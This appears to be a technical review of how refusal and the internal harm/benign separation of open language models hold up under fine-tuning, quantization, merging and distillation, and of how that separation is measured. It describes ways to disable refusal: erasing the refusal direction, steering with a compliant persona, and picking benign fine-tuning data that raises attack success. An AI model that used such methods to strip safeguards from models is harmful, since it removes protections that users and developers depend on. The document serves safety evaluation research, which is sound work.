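# Internal harm separation in language models after fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation

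## Refusal, internal separation and the four ways models are modified

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and, almost always, to refuse requests for help with something harmful. Before release, the developer tests how well the model refuses, but that test covers one set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, and many people run a different set. When the weights are public, anyone can compress them to fit a laptop, train them further on a company's documents, average them with another model's weights, or use them to teach a smaller model. They can then publish the result under a new name without repeating any safety tests.

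Such copies are common. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than 3 million public models, and more than 170,000 models build on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn figures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) attributes 21% of the downloads it traced to fine-tuned derivatives, 16% to models with continued pretraining and only 4% to quantized (compressed) models. Models modified at least twice accounted for 7%. The balance can be very different for an individual model. *Darwin Family* (2026), a paper on a set of merged models, counts about 33,000 downloads of the official weights and about 63,600 of copies from other uploaders, most of them compressed. The Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running compressed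 models on ordinary computers, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

In this section, the reference model is the original, safety-tested model, and a build is a single modified copy of it, such as a 4-bit version. Whether a build still refuses the requests that the reference model refused depends on how the build processes them internally.

### Hidden states and layers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer does two things. An attention step adds information drawn from the token itself and the tokens before it, and a small network called an MLP then adds the result of a calculation on that one vector. If $x_i^{(l)}$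 is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

A hidden state is the vector a model holds for a token after a given layer. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so researchers also call the running total the residual stream. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so a hidden state can reflect only the text up to and including its token.

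After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, producing the reply one token at a time. Before the first run, the software wraps the request in a chat template, which adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. A few tokens with no content of their own therefore sit between the request and the reply, and much of what is known about refusal comes from studying them.

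### The refusal direction

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and good refusals, or on human preferences between answers, until it declines most plainly harmful requests and answers most others.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal effect of this training in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer and every template token after the instruction, they averaged the hidden states of each set and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a pool of candidate directions. They tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when erased and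 caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model least.

Erasing a direction means removing each hidden state's component along it: $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. When the direction was erased at every layer and token, they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

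A line in hidden-state space with these two properties is called a refusal direction. The "single" in the paper's title needs some qualification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The typical cosine similarity between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Erasing the safety direction made safety refusals fall sharply, but 30 to 50% of the other refusals remained. Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including benign ones. One direction is therefore still a fair first description of refusals on safety grounds.

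It is harder to say what the direction represents. In the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, the harmful prompts were nearly always the ones the models refused. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts therefore mixes the harmfulness of a request with the coming refusal, and the calculation cannot separate them.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the model's mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues explain in a post on the forum LessWrong that they began with the observation that a chat model refuses far less without the template tokens after the request. So they compared hidden states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply.

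At each place they located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. Then they took the cases where the model had gone wrong, harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused, and checked which cluster each lay nearer. At the last token of the request, the errors fell in with their content: Zhao and colleagues found answered harmful requests nearer the harmful cluster and refused harmless ones nearer the harmless cluster. At the last token of the prompt the pattern flipped, and the errors grouped by what the model went on to do. (When the paper speaks of a model's "belief" that a request is harmful, it means only which cluster the hidden state is closer to.)

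The difference of averages at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction, along which harmful and benign requests differ. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the two directions are distinct. But adding either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so ordinary steering cannot show that they have different functions.

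To test this, they added a question after the request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm should produce a yes. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The first half of this result is stronger, because a direction that merely triggered refusals would be unlikely to push a model towards "Certainly". The second half is open to another reading, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word that a refusal direction would promote anyway. When the request was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". A commenter under the LessWrong post objected that answering "No" is not refusing, and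 the reply conceded that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words. The test is therefore quite good evidence that harm is represented separately, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement untouched.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since found the same split between harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. The separation varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are closest around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. Treating harmfulness as a single direction is also a simplification. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post on an open model family, reports that subcategories of harm share a structured region but do not converge on one line.

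A model can also stop refusing without much change along its refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona from prompts that told the model to be compliant and prompts that told it the opposite. Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18, too far from −1 for the two simply to cancel. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of a refusal the model has already computed. Their main evidence is that erasing the persona direction at layer 20 brings refusals back to 96.8%, but this is weaker than it looks because they had added the direction at that same layer. Erasing it two layers later restored 85.9%, which is more informative.

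For any modified model this leaves three things to find out:

1. Does it still recognise harm? In measurable terms, do its hidden states still differ between harmful and benign requests? The degree to which they do is its harm separation.
2. Does recognition still lead to refusal?
3. Does it still answer benign requests?

When a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, the answer alone does not show whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it but still did not refuse. Measuring only hidden states can miss the second failure.

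### What the modifications do to the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it takes a little over 4 gigabytes, but each weight must take one of 16 values, which a scale factor adjusts to fit each small group of weights. This changes every weight slightly and doesn't require new training. Some methods run sample text through the model to choose the rounding that changes each layer's output least. Quantized models are not always clearly labelled. Hugging Face has no single flag for them, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular there, had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

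Fine-tuning continues training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight by any amount. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and, for some of the weight matrices, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers. Users can keep the addition in a separate file or add it permanently to the weights. Despite its small size, the addition can still have a large effect because it acts on every token the model processes.

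Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically. The models normally have the same shape and descend from a common ancestor. The simplest method averages their weights. Another uses task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from. For example, adding scaled task vectors from a medical model and a coding model to their common ancestor may produce a model that can do both jobs. Basic merging involves no training, so the procedure includes no check that the merged model still refuses harmful requests.

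Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn from the teacher's written answers or from its full probabilities for each next token. The student has its own weights, whereas a quantized or fine-tuned model is an edited copy of the original. It often has fewer layers, and its hidden states are often shorter, so a direction found in the teacher may have too many entries to apply to the student. The student's refusal behavior has to come from the training examples or from the model it started as.

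People also stack these. The compressed Darwin copies, for instance, are quantized versions of merged models.

### Measuring refusal from the outside

Three rates describe a model's behaviour. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge labels harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model refuses, and it is included because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two.

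Models tend to over-refuse harmless tasks that contain alarming content. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give the example of a request to analyse the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the direction associated with these mistaken refusals varies from task to task and only partly overlaps with the ordinary refusal direction. Erasing the ordinary refusal direction suppressed proper refusals more than mistaken ones. Over-refusal therefore needs to be tested with its own prompts.

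A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still reply with gibberish or something vague and useless, so the refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Some papers nonetheless count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. In the steering results of Maskey and colleagues, for example, the two rates add up to 100% both before the intervention (68 and 32) and after it (20 and 80). To account for replies that are neither, Arditi and colleagues kept two scores. One was based on a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other on how Llama Guard 2, a guard model (a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe), classified the content.

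Zhong and Li gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful prompts, and their results show how far judges can diverge on identical replies. They sorted the replies into refusals, bypasses (real compliance) and degenerate output, and also ran two automatic judges, Llama Guard 3 and StrongREJECT (a classifier that scores how harmful a reply is).

| Condition | Refusal | Bypass | Degenerate | StrongREJECT | Llama Guard 3 |
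|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 7.0% | 41.9% |
| Persona, plus refusal direction at an early layer | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 98.1% |

With the persona added, the attack success rate is 7% or 42% depending on the judge, and it would be 98% if every non-refusal counted as a success. In the last row, the two judges disagree about almost every reply. A separate score for leaked harmful information was close to zero there, so Llama Guard may have been reacting to the tone or topic of largely harmless text, though it is possible that the other two measures missed something. The three-way sorting does not show which explanation is right, because its bypass column follows Llama Guard's results closely in these rows. The "degenerate" category is also imprecise, since it included 25.9% of replies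 from an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, which does not normally produce nonsense that often.

Some of the disagreement arises because the judges measure different things. A phrase search detects apologies, a guard model detects unsafe content, and StrongREJECT grades how harmful the content is. The limit on reply length can also matter. Zhong and Li stopped generation at 150 tokens and Arditi and colleagues at 512, and a reply that opens with a disclaimer may not reach its harmful part within 150 tokens. A difference of a few points between a build's attack success rate and the reference model's is meaningful only if both were tested with the same prompts, length limit and judge.

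## How the separation is measured

Measuring harm separation takes four steps. A researcher chooses harmful and benign prompts, records one hidden state for each, finds a line from the benign group to the harmful one, and measures how far apart the groups are along it. Researchers can make different choices at each step. For the last step, there are at least eight metrics, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

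### From paired prompts to one number

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts for each concept. One pair contrasts a request to build an explosive device at home with a request to build a birdhouse at home. Pairing keeps length, grammar and setting roughly constant, so fewer differences besides harm can distinguish the classes. Larger studies often take harmful prompts from one public dataset and benign prompts from another, which is convenient but causes many of the problems described below.

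The researcher runs each prompt through the model and records the hidden state $h(x)$ at one layer and one token. The choice of token partly determines what is measured. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the prompt. They also checked the tokens in between, and none of those grouped prompts by harmfulness. Most of the studies below use the final token of the input. When a chat template is applied, this is the token where Zhao and colleagues found refusal, so a model that has only stopped refusing may appear to have lost some separation.

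As in the search for a refusal direction, the line is the difference between the two class means, $\mu_H$ for harmful and $\mu_B$ for benign prompts. Each prompt's projection $s(x)$ is its position along that line:

$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_B\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \hat r^{\top} h(x).$$

The same made-up example illustrates every metric. In the reference model, projections average 6 for harmful prompts and 2 for benign ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. Classifying prompts above a threshold of 4 as harmful gives the correct label for about 98% of prompts in each class.

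### Distances and angles

Messenger divides the distance between the average projections by their typical scatter, which gives the separation in pooled standard deviations:

$$D = \frac{\bar s_H-\bar s_B}{\sqrt{(\sigma_H^2+\sigma_B^2)/2}}.$$

Here $D = (6-2)/1 = 4$. Because $D$ divides by the scatter, it stays the same if every hidden state doubles in length. It also stays the same if the direction has turned, as long as the researcher computes a new direction for each model, as Messenger does. A separation of 4 then means that harmful and benign prompts differ along some line, not necessarily the original one.

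The projection gap is the numerator alone, $G = \bar s_H-\bar s_B$, also 4 in the example. When the direction comes from the same prompts, $G$ is the distance between the two class means. It has no natural scale. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 368.78 for a small Gemma model and 20.38 for a small Llama model. Gemma's gap may be larger only because its hidden states contain larger numbers, so the difference doesn't show that Gemma is better at distinguishing harm. A gap is informative only when compared with the same model's gap before modification.

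To detect a turn, researchers take the cosine similarity between the build's direction and the reference model's:

$$\cos\theta = \hat r^{\top}\hat r_0.$$

In one of the distilled Gemma models, Budathoki and colleagues found a cosine of 0.53 between the old and new directions and a gap of 175.60 along the new one, about half the original gap. If both figures describe the same layer, the gap along the old direction is only $0.53 \times 175.60 \approx 93$, a quarter of the original.

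Cosine similarity is unaffected by the distance between the classes, a shift of both classes together, or failures in later layers. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found cosines above 0.97 in every quantized build tested, including builds that refused far less than before quantization.

The Fisher score looks like $D$ but behaves rather differently. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, define it as

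$$F = \frac{\lVert\mu_H-\mu_B\rVert}{d_H+d_B},$$

where $d_H$ and $d_B$ are the average distances of hidden states from their own class mean. This counts scatter in every direction, including thousands that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose the example's hidden states have 4,096 entries and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A typical hidden state then lies about 64 from its class mean, and $F = 4/(64+64) \approx 0.03$, for classes that a single line separates almost perfectly.

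The Fisher score can rise while the class means move closer together, if the scatter shrinks faster. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned WildGuard, a guard model, on benign data. The distance between its class means fell from 11.03 to 7.94, but its Fisher score rose from 0.97 to 1.01. Its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, though they measured refusals by keyword search on only 20 prompts, and WildGuard is designed mainly to output labels.

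### Frozen probes and old thresholds

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. For bell-shaped scores with equal scatter it follows directly from the separation:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_H) > s(x_B)\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D = 4$ this gives about 0.998.

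The scores usually come from a probe, often a logistic regression, that learns a weight for each entry of the hidden state and a threshold. A new probe trained on the build shows whether any linear difference remains. A frozen probe, trained on the reference model and applied unchanged, shows whether the reference model's difference is still there.

Now let a modification slide both classes down by 3, so that harmful projections average 3 and benign ones average −1. The order of the scores has not changed, so separation is still 4 and AUROC still 0.998. But the old threshold is still at 4, and only about 16% of harmful requests now exceed it. Frozen-threshold accuracy, the average of the shares of harmful and benign prompts on the correct side,

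$$A = \tfrac12\big[P(s_H>t)+P(s_B\le t)\big],$$

drops from 98% to 58%, and nearly all of that 58% comes from benign prompts that would have passed anyway.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of six chat models three times on 100 harmful examples, then applied frozen probes at four depths. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across the resulting 72 measurements, but accuracy at the frozen threshold was 0.60 or less in 49 of them (guessing gives 0.50). Accuracy tended to be lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80).

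Lee and colleagues then tried moving the threshold without changing the probe. They scored 100 benign prompts on the modified model and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded. In the worked example, this fully corrects for the slide in scores, and the new threshold of about 0.6 catches 99% of harmful requests.

Resetting the threshold can't correct for a rotation of the line between the harmful and benign class means. Suppose the means stay 4 standard deviations apart, but the line between them turns to a cosine of 0.5 with the old one, and noise is equal in all directions. Along the old line, the means are now only 2 standard deviations apart, and AUROC falls to about 0.92. A threshold that lets 95% of benign prompts pass catches only 64% of harmful ones.

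The repair had mixed results. When Lee and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts they had not used to train the probe or set the threshold, average accuracy rose from 0.602 to 0.713. Some measurements with other models got worse.

### Drift and CKA

Two further metrics compare the build's hidden states with the reference model's on the same prompts. Hossain and colleagues define safety drift as the average distance a hidden state has moved within a chosen "safety subspace", and the drift ratio as that distance divided by the total movement:

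$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert U\,(h(x)-h_0(x))\rVert, \qquad \rho = \frac{\Delta}{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert}.$$

The rows of $U$ are the 32 directions that span the subspace. To find them, Hossain and colleagues subtract each class's mean from its hidden states, stack the results, and add enlarged copies of the difference between the class means. They then use a singular value decomposition to extract the directions in which the stack varies most.

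The enlarged copies are meant to put the class difference near the top. The remaining directions are mostly the main ways prompts differ within a class, such as topic or length, and nothing in the procedure ties those differences to safety. The prompt set has 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct benign ones, so the stack spans at most 57 directions, and the method counts 32 of them as safety directions. A high drift ratio is therefore weak evidence that a modification affected safety in particular. Drift also has no sign, so it is the same whether the classes move apart or together.

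Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares relations between prompts. Let each row of $X$ be one prompt's hidden state minus the overall mean, and let $K = XX^{\top}$, a table of how similar each pair of prompts is. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_0K_1)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_0K_0)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_1K_1)}},$$

with $K_0$ from the reference model and $K_1$ from the build. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is intact. CKA works even when the two models have hidden states of different lengths, so researchers can use it to compare a distilled student with its teacher, where a frozen probe would not fit. But shifting, uniformly rescaling or rigidly rotating all the hidden states leaves it unchanged, and it makes no use of the harmful and benign labels. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, two fine-tuned guard models both had a CKA of 0.83 with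 their originals. One refused much less than before (WildGuard again) and the other, LlamaGuard-3, slightly more.

Raju (2026) argues in *The Geometric Canary* that CKA also understates change because the few directions with the most variance dominate it. Across 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, CKA measured an average change of 12.9%, against 25.1% for Raju's metric. That comparison alone can't show which figure is right. When Raju added noise to sentence-embedding models, the two metrics tracked the loss of accuracy on a sentiment task about equally well, with correlations of 0.937 for CKA and 0.927 for Raju's metric.

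Raju's case against Procrustes distance is stronger. Procrustes rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. It raised an alarm in 44% of cases where accuracy had barely changed, compared with 7.3% for CKA, because tiny differences in thousands of minor directions add up.

The table applies the metrics to the worked example. It assumes 4,096 directions of equal noise, many prompts, and a safety subspace consisting only of the old line. Each class moves as a block, and in the last two columns the midpoint between the classes does not move. The last column is a new case in which the class difference disappears.

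| Metric | Reference | Both classes slide by 3 | Direction turns to cosine 0.5 | Classes merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, new direction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Separation, old direction | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Fisher score | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| AUROC, frozen probe | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Harmful requests above old threshold | 98% | 16% | 84% | 50% |
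| Safety drift | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Drift is largest for the slide, even though the harmful and benign classes remain as far apart as before. CKA barely changes even when the model has stopped distinguishing harmful from benign prompts, because the difference between the classes was a tiny part of the total variance. Real hidden states concentrate their variance in far fewer directions, so real figures would differ. CKA could still miss the loss of separation, though, because the difference between harmful and benign prompts may not lie along one of those dominant directions.

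Identifying all three changes requires comparing a few rows. If separation holds along a new direction but falls along the old one, the direction has turned. If separation holds along both directions but the old threshold fails, the scores have shifted. If separation falls along both, the model has lost some of the distinction.

### High scores that have little to do with harm

All of this assumes that the boundary between the classes is related to harm. In the LessWrong post mentioned earlier, Maruyama and Pace tested that assumption on 39 training checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from its random initial weights to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed directions at layer 15 from harmful prompts in the BeaverTails dataset and benign prompts in Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions.

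AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher before the model had learned anything, although it had been expected to rise as the model learned.

The likely reason is vocabulary. Even an untrained model gives each token its own vector, and its random layers pass along traces of those vectors. If words about weapons or drugs appear mostly in one class, a linear probe can detect these traces. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning, AUROC early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then rose unevenly as training continued and was high again in the finished model, so training does seem to add something beyond vocabulary. The study covers only one model, but that is enough to show that a high AUROC doesn't prove a model has learned what harm is.

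The steering results support the same caution. Maruyama and Pace added directions from several checkpoints to the hidden states of the finished model. The directions from the earliest checkpoints had high AUROC, but adding them made the output incoherent or, after rescaling, failed to change refusal as expected.

A prompt's style can distort the measurement as much as its vocabulary. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one benign dataset and got more than 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same sources. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.5% of the original prompts from AdvBench,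 a standard harmful dataset, but only 20.6% of the harmless versions, labelling the rest harmful. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o reworded those harmless versions, so the probe was evidently reacting to the way AdvBench requests are phrased.

Wang and colleagues also tested probes on new datasets. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B with BeaverTails and Alpaca classified 41.7% of AdvBench prompts as harmful, and one trained with a different harmful dataset classified 15.2% as harmful. They conclude that probes capture surface patterns rather than harmfulness, which is a little too strong. These are accuracies at a fixed threshold, and the slide in the worked example would also produce a score far below 50% on a set of only harmful prompts. Maruyama and Pace, who used AUROC on the same cleaned datasets, also found that scores were near chance in the untrained model and rose fairly steadily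 during training. This suggests that some information about content is present, but training a probe on two mismatched datasets does little to make it use that information, because style already separates the datasets.

Mismatched prompt sets are nonetheless common. Budathoki and colleagues compare harmful prompts from a safety benchmark with instructions from Dolly, a general dataset. Hossain and colleagues compare requests for weapons and malware with 20 factual questions.

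The choice of layer can also mislead. Messenger searches the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the one with the largest separation. Repeating that search for every build selects each build's largest separation and can hide a loss at the layer where the reference model did best. In the recalibration test by Lee and colleagues, accuracy for OLMo-2-7B after the same fine-tuning was 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 but 0.63 to 0.70 at layer 24. Searching for a better layer does not remove the confounds, though, because Wang and colleagues found the same collapse on new data at the first, middle and last layers.

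Small samples also inflate the measured separation, because the direction between the class means reflects noise in those means as well as the real difference. Suppose the worked example has 16 independent prompts per class and noise in 100 directions. The expected squared distance between the measured means is $4^2 + 2\times100/16 = 28.5$, so the measured separation is about 5.3. On new prompts, the same direction gives a separation of about 3.0, below the true value of 4. Messenger notes an upward bias of this sort, and in one model the reported separation was above its own 95% interval.

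### Controls

A sound measurement needs the following:

1. **A word-count baseline on the same prompts.** Lee and colleagues found that word frequencies alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, which leaves a probe almost nothing to add. When they drew both classes from a single dataset, the word baseline fell to between 0.834 and 0.846, and their frozen probes beat it in 67 of 72 measurements. Only the margin over the baseline counts in the probe's favour.
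2. **Benign prompts with alarming words, and harmful prompts without them.** XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous, includes one about how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues found that probes labelled 40 to 80% of its safe prompts harmful.
3. **A model without safety training, measured in the same way.** Lee and colleagues found that base models separated the prompts nearly as well as their aligned versions, so most of the score cannot be credited to alignment.
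4. **A layer, token and template fixed in advance.** The choice should use the reference model and a separate set of prompts, before anyone has looked at the build. Reporting several depths is better still.
5. **Prompts that played no part in fitting the direction, the probe or the threshold.** For Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues report frozen AUROCs of 0.892 to 0.997 on prompts the probe had trained on. On new prompts the range was 0.824 to 0.942, and the word baseline was 0.813, so at the low end the probe's advantage had almost gone.
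6. **Shuffled labels, many times over.** Maruyama and Pace assigned the harmful and benign labels at random 20 times and got a reassuring average AUROC of 0.512. At later checkpoints, however, single runs strayed far from 0.5 in both directions, because a random split can happen to line up with some strong existing pattern. One shuffle is not enough, and the real score has to stand clear of the whole spread.
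7. **A harmlessly modified copy for comparison.** Any modification moves the numbers somewhat. When Lee and colleagues recalibrated the threshold on a copy fine-tuned with benign data, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points, so a difference of that size in a suspect build is not evidence of damage.

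## Fine-tuning that leaves the separation in place but weakens refusal

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), the training data were the instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly, with nothing malicious added. Training on harmful examples does more damage, and a handful can be enough, but a provider can screen for those, while a filter will find very little to flag in a harmless dataset.

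Later experiments agree on the direction of the effect, though its size varies a lot. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass over Dolly raised the average StrongREJECT scores of three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters well above their starting values, to between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even school maths problems weakened refusal in two models, although less than harmful data did. *DataRx* (2026) uses new experiments to dispute the earlier view of Eiras and colleagues that people with benign, task-specific data were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

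### Which harmless examples do the damage

Fine-tuning on some harmless examples weakens refusal far more than fine-tuning on others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for these examples using gradients, which give the small change to the weights that training on an example would make. They picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe ones. According to Reddy and colleagues, training on these 100 raised attack success to above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were common among the selected examples.

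Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, turned the idea into a score for every example in a dataset. They first made two task vectors, a "danger" vector by training the model on harmful data and a "safety" vector by training it to prefer safe answers. For a training example $z$, they computed the update $\Delta W_m(z)$ that one training step would make to each weight matrix $m$, scaled it to length one, and measured how much further it pointed along the danger vector than along the safety vector:

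$$\text{risk}(z)=\sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle.$$

They then sorted Dolly by risk, took five groups of 1,000 examples from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. Attack success was 71.27% for the copy trained on the riskiest group, and 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55% for those trained on progressively safer groups.

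When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the gradient method of He and colleagues on the same data, the supposedly riskiest group gave 3.45% and the middle one 38.73%. People with a competing method made that comparison, so it might be unfair, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, saw something similar with Llama 3. The 1,000 Dolly examples that the older method ranked as most dangerous gave 79.25% attack success on one benchmark and the 1,000 it ranked as safest gave 55.50%. Random examples gave only 37%. Screening by content fared no better at the safe end. The examples that Llama Guard 3 rated safest gave 66.75%. (Six figures in another of the paper's tables appear identically under both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, presumably through a copying mistake, so the exact values need some caution.)

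It is less clear what the damaging examples have in common. Zhang and colleagues found that the riskiest examples in Dolly were mostly open-ended questions and brainstorming with long answers, while the safest were mostly classification and information extraction. In one high-risk example, the writer asks how to trick a parent into believing they are too sick for school, and the answer recommends holding a thermometer against a lightbulb. This is hardly dangerous, but the answer goes along with a slightly dubious request, so parts of Dolly are not entirely benign.

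Reddy and colleagues searched Tulu 3, a training set of 939,343 examples, for those whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. They found failed code runs, arithmetic word problems and simple programming tasks. The risky examples were clearly shorter than the rest in 6 of 11 major subsets, which doesn't fit the long answers in Dolly. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that short answers get high risk scores if the updates are not scaled to the same size, even when training on them does no extra damage. Reddy and colleagues suggest that examples with very direct answers teach the model to comply immediately. They call these patterns only suggestive, and nobody seems to have tested the idea by changing only how direct the answers are.

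Similarity within the training set might matter too. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters by hidden state and fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 examples from a cluster of questions that ask for lists. The harmfulness score rose from 0 to 56.33%, compared with 40.67% for the 100 examples chosen by resemblance to harmful data. They take this as evidence that training on a narrow set of similar examples breaks refusal, but the Alpaca result could also be due to something peculiar to list questions.

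Their main experiment concerns the safety data that originally taught the model to refuse. Developers rarely publish that data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models from the Llama 2 base model, using general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. After fine-tuning, models whose safety examples resembled the fine-tuning task were up to 10.33% more harmful than models whose examples were unlike it. *DataRx* suggests the opposite, citing studies that link the loss of safety to a mismatch between safety data and task data. These claims may be compatible because Hsiung and colleagues varied what the model learned before fine-tuning, while some of the remedies discussed in *DataRx* add safety examples during fine-tuning, when examples in an unfamiliar format may do little to protect the model.

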